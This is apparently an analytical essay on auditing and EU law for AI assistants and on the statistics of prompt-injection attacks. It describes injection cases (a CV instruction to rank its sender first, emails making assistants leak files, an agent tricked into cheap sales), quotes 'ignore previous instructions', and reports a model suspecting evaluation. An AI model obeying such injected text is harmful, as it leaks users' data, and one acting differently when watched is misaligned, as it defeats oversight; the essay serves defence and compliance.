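Five American accounting and auditing associations sponsor the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Companies most commonly use its 2013 framework to evaluate their internal control over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). The auditor has to use the same framework as the company. COSO released its guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026, and Deloitte recommends treating the guidance as an extension of the framework, not as a rulebook.

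In its guidance, COSO concludes that controls should treat a generative model's outputs as "claims requiring validation", because they are probabilistic and can be wrong even when worded confidently. If the assistant reports that a draft contains no customer data, a person or another tool has to check the draft before the company can count the result as a safeguard. Before using a generative model, the company should ask whether it needs one, since rule-based automation or older kinds of machine learning are sometimes more reliable.

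How much evidence the company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's outputs as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. For example, management relies on a system that matches accounting entries to supporting documents if a manager approves the entries after looking only at the system's matches. Management does not rely on the system if it only suggests matches and an employee redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review.

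A company that relies on the AI should document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples and dealt with exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. If it doesn't rely on the AI, the expectations may be lower. The distinction between relying and not relying is less clear than the examples suggest. If the employee redoes 60 matches out of 6,000, the company still seems to be relying on the AI, because the other 5,940 depend on the AI's output and on whatever the 60 show about it.

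COSO lists five ways of gaining evidence that such a control works, which a company can combine:

- People review the outputs, either by redoing the work or by sampling exceptions.
- The company tests the system on a prepared set of cases, including unusual ones.
- It compares the outputs of independent models, or checks a model against a conventional algorithm.
- It monitors the outputs continuously for anomalies and gradual changes.
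- A third party reviews or certifies the model and its outputs.

The five methods do not include mathematical proof, though nothing in the guidance rules it out. All five are better at finding ordinary mistakes than at stopping an attacker. Two models that each miss 1% of leaks would together miss only one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but an email written to fool one model may well fool the other. Monitoring may detect a leak only after the data has gone. The guidance does recommend simulated attacks as one form of periodic evaluation, which would at least test the model on inputs designed to fool it.

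COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure "may need to evolve" because generative AI is probabilistic. Instead of a single pass or fail, a company would set tolerances for several measures, including accuracy, bias, data leakage and the pace of changes to the model. For some measures this would hardly be new, since auditors have worked with tolerable rates for decades. A tolerance for data leakage is more awkward, because the company would be stating how many leaks it considers acceptable. The guidance proposes no figure for it.

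The guidance also lists susceptibility to prompt injection among the deficiencies a company may find in its AI systems. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, every assistant that reads outside email has this deficiency. But a deficiency does not necessarily make a company's controls ineffective. In an audit of financial controls under AS 2201, the auditor judges a deficiency's severity by how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large the error could be. The auditor does not have to put a percentage on the likelihood, and considers other controls that compensate for the weakness.

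One of COSO's cases involves such a remedy. An AI assistant had begun to put unpublished product plans into draft emails to customers. The company added filters and monitoring, and required human review before the assistant could share drafts externally. The model could still make the same mistake, but a reviewer could now catch it before the email reached a customer.

Deloitte advises companies to agree with their auditors early on what counts as sufficient evidence for AI-enabled controls, which suggests that the question is not yet settled.

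### From financial reporting to SOC 2

A SOC 2 examination covers security and related matters. The auditor follows the standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, not the PCAOB's, and assesses controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) describes a later revision that changed the guidance on applying the criteria but not the criteria themselves.

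Much of the auditors' approach carries over to SOC 2. AICPA aligned the criteria with the 17 principles of COSO's framework, and the aim is again "reasonable assurance of achieving the entity's objectives". The criteria cover controls that detect security failures as well as those that prevent them. They also require a company to manage changes to its systems and prevent unauthorised ones, which for an AI assistant would sensibly include changes to its prompts. SOC 2 auditors take samples too. The audit firm Linford & Co lists the tolerable rate of deviation among the main things they must consider.

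The benchmarking rule does not automatically carry over to SOC 2, because the criteria set out what controls should achieve and leave testing methods to other AICPA documents. The reporting also differs. An auditor of financial controls gives an opinion on the whole system, and investors may never learn of a few deviations in one control. A customer who reads a type 2 SOC 2 report can see that the supervisor missed two of 60 approvals and decide whether that matters.

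Processing integrity is one of the five categories that a SOC 2 report can cover. Its criteria require processing to be good enough to meet the company's objectives, and the auditor seeks only reasonable assurance that it is. AICPA's description of the category comes closer to demanding perfection, because it concerns whether systems work "free from error, delay, omission, and unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation". No generative model could meet that description literally, and neither could people doing the same work.

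In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come from the requirements for the system and from the company's commitments to its customers, in contracts, service agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. The company therefore partly sets the standard its controls are tested against. If it promises that its assistant will never send customer data outside the firm, the auditor has to test the controls against that promise. If it promises to use certain safeguards and report incidents promptly, statistical evidence is easier to apply. A company that cannot prove its assistant is safe should be careful about making absolute promises in its contracts.

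A good SOC 2 report does not show that a company has obeyed the law because, according to the AICPA, auditors generally do not use the SOC 2 criteria to report on legal compliance. The reports also vary in quality. *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, warns that auditors often sign reports within days or weeks, and that a poor report can leave a company unaware of real gaps.

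AICPA is revising the SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria and will accept comments on its draft until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported in October that AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a separate certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents.

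### Traceable evidence and certainty

These standards strengthen an objection to the argument for proof, which is that auditors want evidence they can trace rather than certainty. COSO describes the goal of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork". The records should show what the company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. For uses with a significant impact, they might include prompts, outputs, the model version and settings. A company can keep all of these records even if nobody can fully predict the model's behaviour.

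The objection is right about certainty, but traceability is not enough either, because a log can also record a failure. AS 2201 also requires auditors to test a selected control directly. They cannot infer that it works from the absence of detected errors in the accounts. Similarly, a year without a known leak may mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody attacked the assistant or that nobody noticed a leak.

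Auditors therefore want traceable evidence that the control works well enough, and under AS 1000 they should not accept evidence that is "less than persuasive". The evidence they need depends on the risk. For a control on expense claims, sixty items tested without an error might be enough. If an assistant can send any customer's file to anyone, an auditor could reasonably find even 3,000 test emails without a failure unpersuasive and ask for a fixed limit on which files the assistant can open. The company could then show the auditor the code that enforces the limit and the results of a few tests, without proving anything about the model.

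## What security law requires: absolute duties and duties of degree

Auditors can ask for more or less evidence depending on the risk, but regulators have to enforce the law as it is worded. Premise 1 of the argument for proof is that rules require evidence that a security control holds in every case. A law that simply prohibited leaks would come close to requiring this. Most security laws instead set a duty of degree, under which a firm must take measures that are "appropriate" or "reasonable", or that reflect the "state of the art" (roughly, the best established practice of the day). A few contain duties that look absolute. Three EU laws matter most for AI security: the GDPR, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

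### Appropriate security in the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies that handle personal data to take technical and organisational measures to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe any harm to people would be. An assistant that can open medical records therefore needs stronger protection than one that can open delivery addresses. The article also mentions regularly testing whether the safeguards work.

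The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in December 2023, in case C-340/21, after hackers had stolen the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself show that the agency's measures were inappropriate, because the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it. But the agency, not the people suing it, had to prove that its measures were appropriate. The court also declined to require an expert's report as evidence. A company can therefore meet its burden of proof without showing that its safeguards never fail.

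### Resilience in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act deals directly with attacks on AI, but only for high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. An assistant that answers customers' emails would usually not be covered. The same assistant probably would be if the company used it to rank job applicants, because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. An applicant could attack such a system by hiding an instruction in a CV that tells the model to rank it first.

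The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page consists almost entirely of duties of degree. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's level of accuracy, which would be pointless if every system had to be perfectly accurate. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. This wording sounds stricter than "appropriate" and, unlike the GDPR, does not mention cost, but it still allows for limits to resilience.

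The first sentence of paragraph 5, on attacks, has no such qualifier. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system works or what it produces. The rest of the paragraph suggests that this does not mean every attack must fail. Technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks, and "where appropriate" they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Firms would not need measures for responding to attacks if prevention always worked. The attacks covered include data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

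Lawyers have read the paragraph in much the same way. The law firm Lewis Silkin finds "some element of proportionality" in it, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) argues that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance, which is less than preventing every disruption. The paragraph does not list prompt injection by name, but its opening sentence covers the attack, because an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to change the system's output.

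None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated July 8, moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems with a listed use, such as hiring. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is now August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on July 27. A system already on the market before its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

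The same amendment shows how little certainty lawmakers expect even from a ban. From December 2, 2026, it prohibits certain AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the provider of an image generator does not intend it for this, the ban applies only where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and reasonable safeguards are missing. The law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. The recitals' examples include training a model to refuse and filtering its output, neither of which works every time. If safeguards that only reduce the likelihood of prohibited output can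 satisfy a ban, it is hard to read "appropriate" in Article 15 as requiring more.

The amendment also lists codes for the kinds of AI that an outside assessor is competent to examine. One code covers generative AI, and another includes AI agents. So, unlike draft Annex 22, the AI Act does not exclude generative models from its most demanding category.

### Robustness without a number

A duty of degree is easier to meet if someone says what degree is enough. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object that Article 15 sets general aims for robustness without parameters, metrics or thresholds. They argue that "robustness" means little until a provider has specified which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes in the input the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the model.

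For example, they compare two systems that look for disease in medical images using the same broad type of neural network. One finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones as well. Both are sensible tests of robustness, but passing one shows little about whether a system would pass the other. The X-ray test involved no attacker, so a provider could report a result like that as evidence of robustness without having learned anything about security.

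The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the legal duties it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues gave the new target as early 2026. In July 2026, lawmakers were still citing the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems is numbered prEN 18282.

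The standards bodies have adopted a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it distinguishes three ways of assessing robustness: statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops; empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement; and formal methods, which provide mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions. Proof is therefore one option, and not the obvious choice for a large language model.

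Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be specific enough. The Commission's research centre wants a few general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues call hardly feasible. They also find that the existing work largely leaves out generative models. They propose linking general standards to specific ones for fields such as healthcare, with a shared collection of recommended tests that providers can help update.

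Under their proposal, the firm with the applicant-ranking assistant would know which attacks to try. There would be no single pass mark, because they think tolerances should be tighter where errors do more harm. Others have proposed numerical thresholds, but Article 15 has none. Tamponi and colleagues worry that vagueness will lead to superficial compliance. It could equally lead a cautious firm to aim for certainty, because nobody has told the firm what level of security is enough.

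### The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA) sets security rules for products that connect to a device or network, from smart fridges to downloaded software. Most of its duties start on December 11, 2027. Annex I requires that products "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This wording comes closest to premise 1, but the duty applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's own assessment of the risks.

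The words "known" and "exploitable" narrow the duty further. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) state that a product need not be free from all vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. In the FAQs' example, a smartphone maker may conclude that a flaw is not exploitable if an attacker could skip the password check only by taking the phone apart and disturbing its circuits with a laser. The maker can also take into account other controls that would block the attack.

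Under the European Commission's March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, a maker counts as knowing about a flaw if a public database lists it, a researcher has reported it, the maker's own tests have found it, or reliable media have reported it prominently. The maker then has a limited time to check whether the flaw affects its product. The draft calls the whole duty "a risk-based obligation".

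The Commission published its final guidance on July 27. As Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) explains, a maker that discovers an exploitable flaw just before a release has to weigh how severe it is, how easy it is to exploit and how much harm it could do against any good reason to wait briefly, such as a slightly later release that would fix other flaws too. Cost, commercial strategy and the maker's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons on their own. The CRA is stricter here than the GDPR, which lists cost among the things a company may consider.

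Once a product is on the market, the maker must deal with new vulnerabilities without delay, but does not have to patch every one. According to the Commission's FAQs, a home hub that strangers could take over may need an immediate patch, while a router with a flaw in code it never runs may need only a note in the records and a clean-up in the next regular release. According to Freshfields, a playbook from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, allows a maker to accept a risk for a defined period if the maker records the reasoning, an owner and a review date.

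The guidance also affects what counts as good statistical evidence. Makers have to test their products regularly, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that mechanically repeating the same tests is not enough. Makers must also review whether new threats require new tests. A firm that ran the same 299 emails through its assistant every year would have a yearly record of an upper bound on the failure rate, but would still fall short of this duty if attackers had changed their methods.

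### Whether a product open to prompt injection can comply

Suppose a software firm sells an email program with a built-in assistant. The CRA would cover the program, including any remote processing that the firm designed itself and that one of the program's functions depends on. It would generally not cover an assistant sold purely as a cloud service, which excludes many AI assistants. The firm still has its duties if it uses another company's model because, as the law firm CMS points out, a business that builds a model into its own product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer. CMS adds that, with commercial models, the weakness typically arises in the integration, for example when the product feeds emails to the model.

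A product that is open to prompt injection clearly has a vulnerability under the CRA, whose definition includes any "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit. It is slightly less clear whether that vulnerability counts as known. Public databases mostly list specific flaws in specific products, such as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI systems, argues that the phrase "known exploitable vulnerability" becomes unclear when the flaw is a probabilistic tendency rather than a fixed error in a line of code. But the definition does not require an attack to work every time. A maker also could not easily claim ignorance of a weakness that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has publicly described, especially if the maker's own tests had found successful attacks.

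Whether an attacker could exploit the weakness in practice is harder to judge and depends on the rest of the product. If the assistant can only draft a reply from the current email, and the user has to press send, a hidden instruction may produce little more than a strange draft. If it can search all the user's files and send messages unprompted, EchoLeak is good evidence that attackers could use the weakness under real conditions.

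The maker of the more powerful assistant could not rely on the allowance for a short delay, because no fix for prompt injection is on the way. According to Orrick, the European Commission accepts in its guidance that nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely, but it requires makers to address the remaining risk sufficiently before they sell. Where the available measures cannot do that, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A warning in the manual would not be enough because, under the Commission's draft, telling users about a risk cannot compensate for design shortcomings.

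The best reading is that a product can contain a model known to be vulnerable to prompt injection if the rest of the product keeps a successful injection from doing serious harm. An assistant with free access to files and outgoing mail would have trouble complying even if its measured leak rate were very low. The maker could fix this by removing that access or requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything out, and neither fix needs a proof that the model is secure.

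The Commission does not appear to have applied the test to prompt injection. It has said that it may issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together. A high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential requirements already counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The comment period for CEN's draft standard on handling vulnerabilities, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), closed in March 2026. At the end of July, the Official Journal had not cited any CRA standard, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so no maker could yet claim the presumption of conformity.

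### How a duty hardens on its way to the engineer

Engineers who build an assistant usually work from a list of requirements that someone else has derived from the law, and such a list can easily omit the law's qualifiers. Bauer Group's compliance page *Accuracy, Robustness, Cybersecurity*, for example, turns paragraph 5 of Article 15 into the instruction "Address Model Poisoning, Data Poisoning and Adversarial Examples", without the words "where appropriate". *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* from myctrl.tools presents the article as a "control" whose requirements include protection against data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and it still gives the old deadline of August 2, 2026.

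An article in Cybersecurity Magazine similarly overstates the CRA, describing the duty as making sure that a product enters the market "without any exploitable vulnerability". Leaving out the CRA's word "known" changes the task, because a maker can deal with every flaw it has found but cannot show by testing that there are no others. The article says makers must prove this, but the proof it describes is an audit trail linking each risk to a control.

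A checklist can leave a duty as a matter of degree. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, groups some items separately as "non-binary", meaning they need a judgement in context rather than a tick. Even so, one of those items is that robustness testing "covers all relevant scenarios", which nobody testing a language model could confidently claim.

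Standards can also make a duty stricter. Tamponi and colleagues report that the technical report on neural networks defines robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances". The definition doesn't require firms to reach that level, and a firm could still aim for an appropriate amount of robustness. But an engineer who sees only the definition might reasonably think that a single successful attack means failure. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and according to the Commission's FAQs, makers can show compliance by other technical means if they document them. But a firm that departs from the standard gives up the presumption of conformity and has to make its own case, so many will treat every clause as compulsory. Even guidance can have some of the same effect. Jones Day (2026) describes the CRA guidance as non-binding, but notes that authorities and assessors are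 expected to look to it.

In a contract, a supplier can promise more than the law requires. For example, a customer's security questionnaire might ask whether a product is free of exploitable vulnerabilities and offer only "yes" and "no" as answers. If the supplier ticks "yes" and signs, a SOC 2 auditor may hold it to that promise. But a contract can't weaken the CRA's duty. For products made to order, the parties can agree to depart from only two of the Act's requirements, on secure default settings and free security updates, according to the Commission's FAQs.

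Fines and liability give firms a reason to err on the strict side. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover under the CRA, and €15 million or 3% under Article 15. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, ties liability to the safety that people are entitled to expect. Freshfields notes that a maker can stay responsible for a defect that a security update could have prevented. Because this liability does not depend on fault, a firm can take appropriate care and still have to pay, which gives it a legal reason to try to prevent every failure. However, the directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, so a leaked business file would rarely qualify.

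For most firms, however, the practical response to liability is to keep better records. Freshfields advises makers to document why they fixed, delayed or accepted each vulnerability, so they can defend the decision later. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, had sought protection through guidance. Its *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) asked for confirmation that good vulnerability handling could count as mitigation when a maker cannot update products remotely before they go on sale.

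### NIST's controls

The EU laws state a result and leave the measures to the firm, whereas NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lists specific measures, called controls, in unqualified terms. Organisations then adjust these controls. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which inputs a system must check for validity or how soon staff must install a security update. An overlay is a ready-made selection and adaptation of controls for one kind of system, and NIST is developing overlays for AI assistants and agents. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, while most firms that use it do so by choice or because a contract requires it.

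The catalogue does include requirements for proof, in two optional additions to control SA-17. The first requires a developer to write a formal model of a security policy and prove that the model is consistent and sufficient to enforce the policy. The second requires a proof, "to the extent feasible", that the system's top-level specification matches that model. NIST includes neither in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Both concern the design of a system that enforces a policy. For the email assistant, that would be the software that controls whether a message may be sent, not the language model.

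### How much of the demand comes from the law

The European texts give premise 1 little support. None of the three laws makes a firm show that a safeguard works in every case. That demand comes mostly from checklists, contracts and cautious readings of the law, and partly from liability without fault. The laws do put the burden of producing evidence on the firm, and the CRA can force a maker to redesign a product, whatever the cost, if the maker cannot control its risks. A good average score on a set of test emails would not meet these requirements.

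A firm can resist a hardened requirement by citing the legal text, but only if it has done the risk assessment that the text assumes. Without one, it cannot rely on "appropriate" or "where applicable", because it cannot explain why the measures it left out were unnecessary. A small supplier may also find it cheaper to promise what a large customer asks for in a questionnaire than to argue about the wording of Annex I.

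## Why a low failure rate does not settle security against an attacker

A firm required to have only "appropriate" security must still show that its security is appropriate, and a low failure rate is the easiest evidence to collect for an AI assistant. Under draft Annex 22, an inspector could accept such a rate for a model that rejects cracked vials. No test of a generative model can show that a control holds against an attacker in every case (premise 2 of the argument for proof). But a measured rate can still be useful if the firm knows how many attempts an attacker will get and what happens after a failed attempt.

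### Accidents and attacks

Suppose one ordinary email in a million contains an odd combination of words that makes an email assistant leak a customer's file. A company that tests the assistant on 3,000 ordinary emails has a 99.7% chance of seeing no leak. A clean result is a fair guide to accidental leaks, since at 10,000 emails a day the assistant would leak only about once every 100 days. But an attacker who finds the combination can send it every day, and nearly all of those emails will cause a leak.

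The test estimates what share of ordinary emails cause a leak, and accidental leaks happen at that rate because they come from ordinary mail. An attacker needs only one email that causes a leak, so what matters is how hard it is to find, not how rare it is in ordinary mail. A test that produces no leaks gives little information about how hard the search is. Inspecting vials for cracks does not present this problem, because nobody is redesigning the cracks to get past the inspection model.

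Testers can narrow the gap by using known attacks instead of ordinary mail, but a fixed list of attacks is still a sample, and an attacker can write one that is not on it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that published defences which had looked strong in fixed tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Developers accept this too, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

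A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it said more often than earlier Claude models did that it suspected it was being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The zero-failure formula assumes that the test emails resemble the real ones, and that assumption is weaker if the model can tell them apart, even if a person cannot.

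### What repetition does to a small probability

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Attempts | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

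If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts and is almost sure to succeed within 1,000. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. The failure rate in the middle column is roughly the lowest a company could claim after 2,995 tests without a failure, and at that rate a persistent attacker would still probably succeed.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over 200 companies, one with an assistant that always leaks and 199 with assistants that never do. An attacker who picks one company at random has a 0.5% chance of success, and another 999 attempts on the same company do not improve it. When some targets are merely weaker than others, repeated attempts on a random target are still less likely to succeed even once than the formula predicts from the average rate, because later successes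 tend to fall on targets the attacker has already broken.

Test results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The formula therefore gave a reasonable estimate for a short attack but far too high an estimate for a long one. Even so, a 63% chance of a breach would reassure few auditors, and an attacker who does not mind which company leaks can move on to another. In the example of the 200 companies, an attacker who tries each company once is certain to find the one that leaks.

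An attacker may also learn from each refusal, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker kept rephrasing the request. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single prompts to 24.7% for conversations. The conversations averaged about five prompts, and five independent attempts at 2.7% would have only about a 13% chance of at least one success. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks were different. Amazon's Nova Micro did better in the conversations, where 30.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 64.9% for single prompts. Cisco's attackers also talked to the model directly, which the sender of a malicious email usually cannot do.

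A company can try to limit the number of attempts. With *p* at 0.5%, a cap of ten leaves the attacker a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Caps work well on a login page, where software can lock an account after several wrong passwords. They work less well on an inbox that has to accept mail from strangers, because the attacker can use a new address for every attempt.

Detection is more promising. Suppose that the company notices each failed attempt with probability *d*, and that noticing one ends the attack. Every attempt then succeeds, fails and gives the attacker away, or fails unnoticed and lets the attacker try again. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

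*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 0.5%, noticing only one in ten failed attempts cuts the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to about 4.8%, however long the attacker keeps trying. Noticing half of them cuts it to 1%. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends monitoring because attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed attempts by the model to use a tool may reveal one in its early stages. A company that logs such failures and acts on them can therefore be much safer than one that does not, even at the same modest attack rate.

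The formula assumes, however, that the attacker practises on the company's own assistant. If the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy, make hundreds of failed attempts in private and send the company only the email that works. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This argument holds for a system a company built for itself, but less so for a product like Microsoft 365 Copilot, which any business can buy.

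Keeping a system's details secret may not be enough either. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, giving GPT-Red incomplete knowledge of the underlying system. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red got the agent to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

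### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection does not

All these calculations start from a *p* above zero, but programmers know how to make *p* zero for SQL injection. Suppose a web page lets visitors look up an order by surname, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever they type into a database command. A visitor can type a quotation mark to end the surname early, then add a condition that is always true, and the database will return everyone's orders.

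With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The visitor's text arrives separately to fill the slot, so it can't change that structure. The database treats the text as a surname, searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This works for any text, so an attacker gains nothing by trying a thousand times instead of once. The remaining risk is that a programmer forgets to use a parameterised query somewhere, which a reviewer can find by reading the code.

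A language model has no separate slot for data. The three main defences David C lists are detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise real instructions, and marking outside material as data. Each can lower *p*, but they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model does not itself make. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are endless ways to say the same thing.

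David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them. A bank's payment program would be a confused deputy if a customer could get it to move money from another customer's account. Programmers can usually fix conventional programs like this, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A company should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Its safeguards should focus on ordinary software that restricts what the system can do, whatever the model outputs.

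The NCSC said in December 2025 that the risk of prompt injection remains and may rule out some uses, and its position also covers products sold as a remedy. David C writes that none of these products removes the risk, and that buyers should beware of any that claims to "stop" prompt injection. OpenAI conceded the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

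This judgement is based on how current models work and has not been proved, so someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Until then, the history of SQL injection gives reason for concern. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are now building AI into their products in the same way. Prompt injection has no complete fix like the one programmers were able to spread during that decade.

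### Measured attack rates in 2026

Developers have made models much harder to attack. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security, runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. It chose the attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models. According to Anthropic, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, even without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

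Gray Swan has since published results for newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, from December, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest failure rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which a company can download and run itself, has the highest, at 94.3%. Running a model on its own computers helps a company show an auditor that nothing has changed, but it does not make the model harder to deceive.

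The benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic also reports tests in which an attacker had optimised its methods on the test scenarios or professional testers had written the attacks. The extra defences in these tests included probes, which flag anything in incoming material that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

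| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without extra defences | With extra defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The two figures in a cell can lead to opposite conclusions. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but they fully protected only two more of the 40 scenarios. The probes would seriously hinder an attacker who gets one attempt but hardly affect one who gets 200. A company that gives its auditor an attack rate should therefore say how many attempts the attacker had.

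The successes were also concentrated in certain scenarios. With the same 2.05% chance of getting past the probes on every attempt, the earlier attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 18. A company whose use of the model resembles one of the other 22 may be fairly safe from that attacker, but one whose use resembles the 18 faces an above-average risk.

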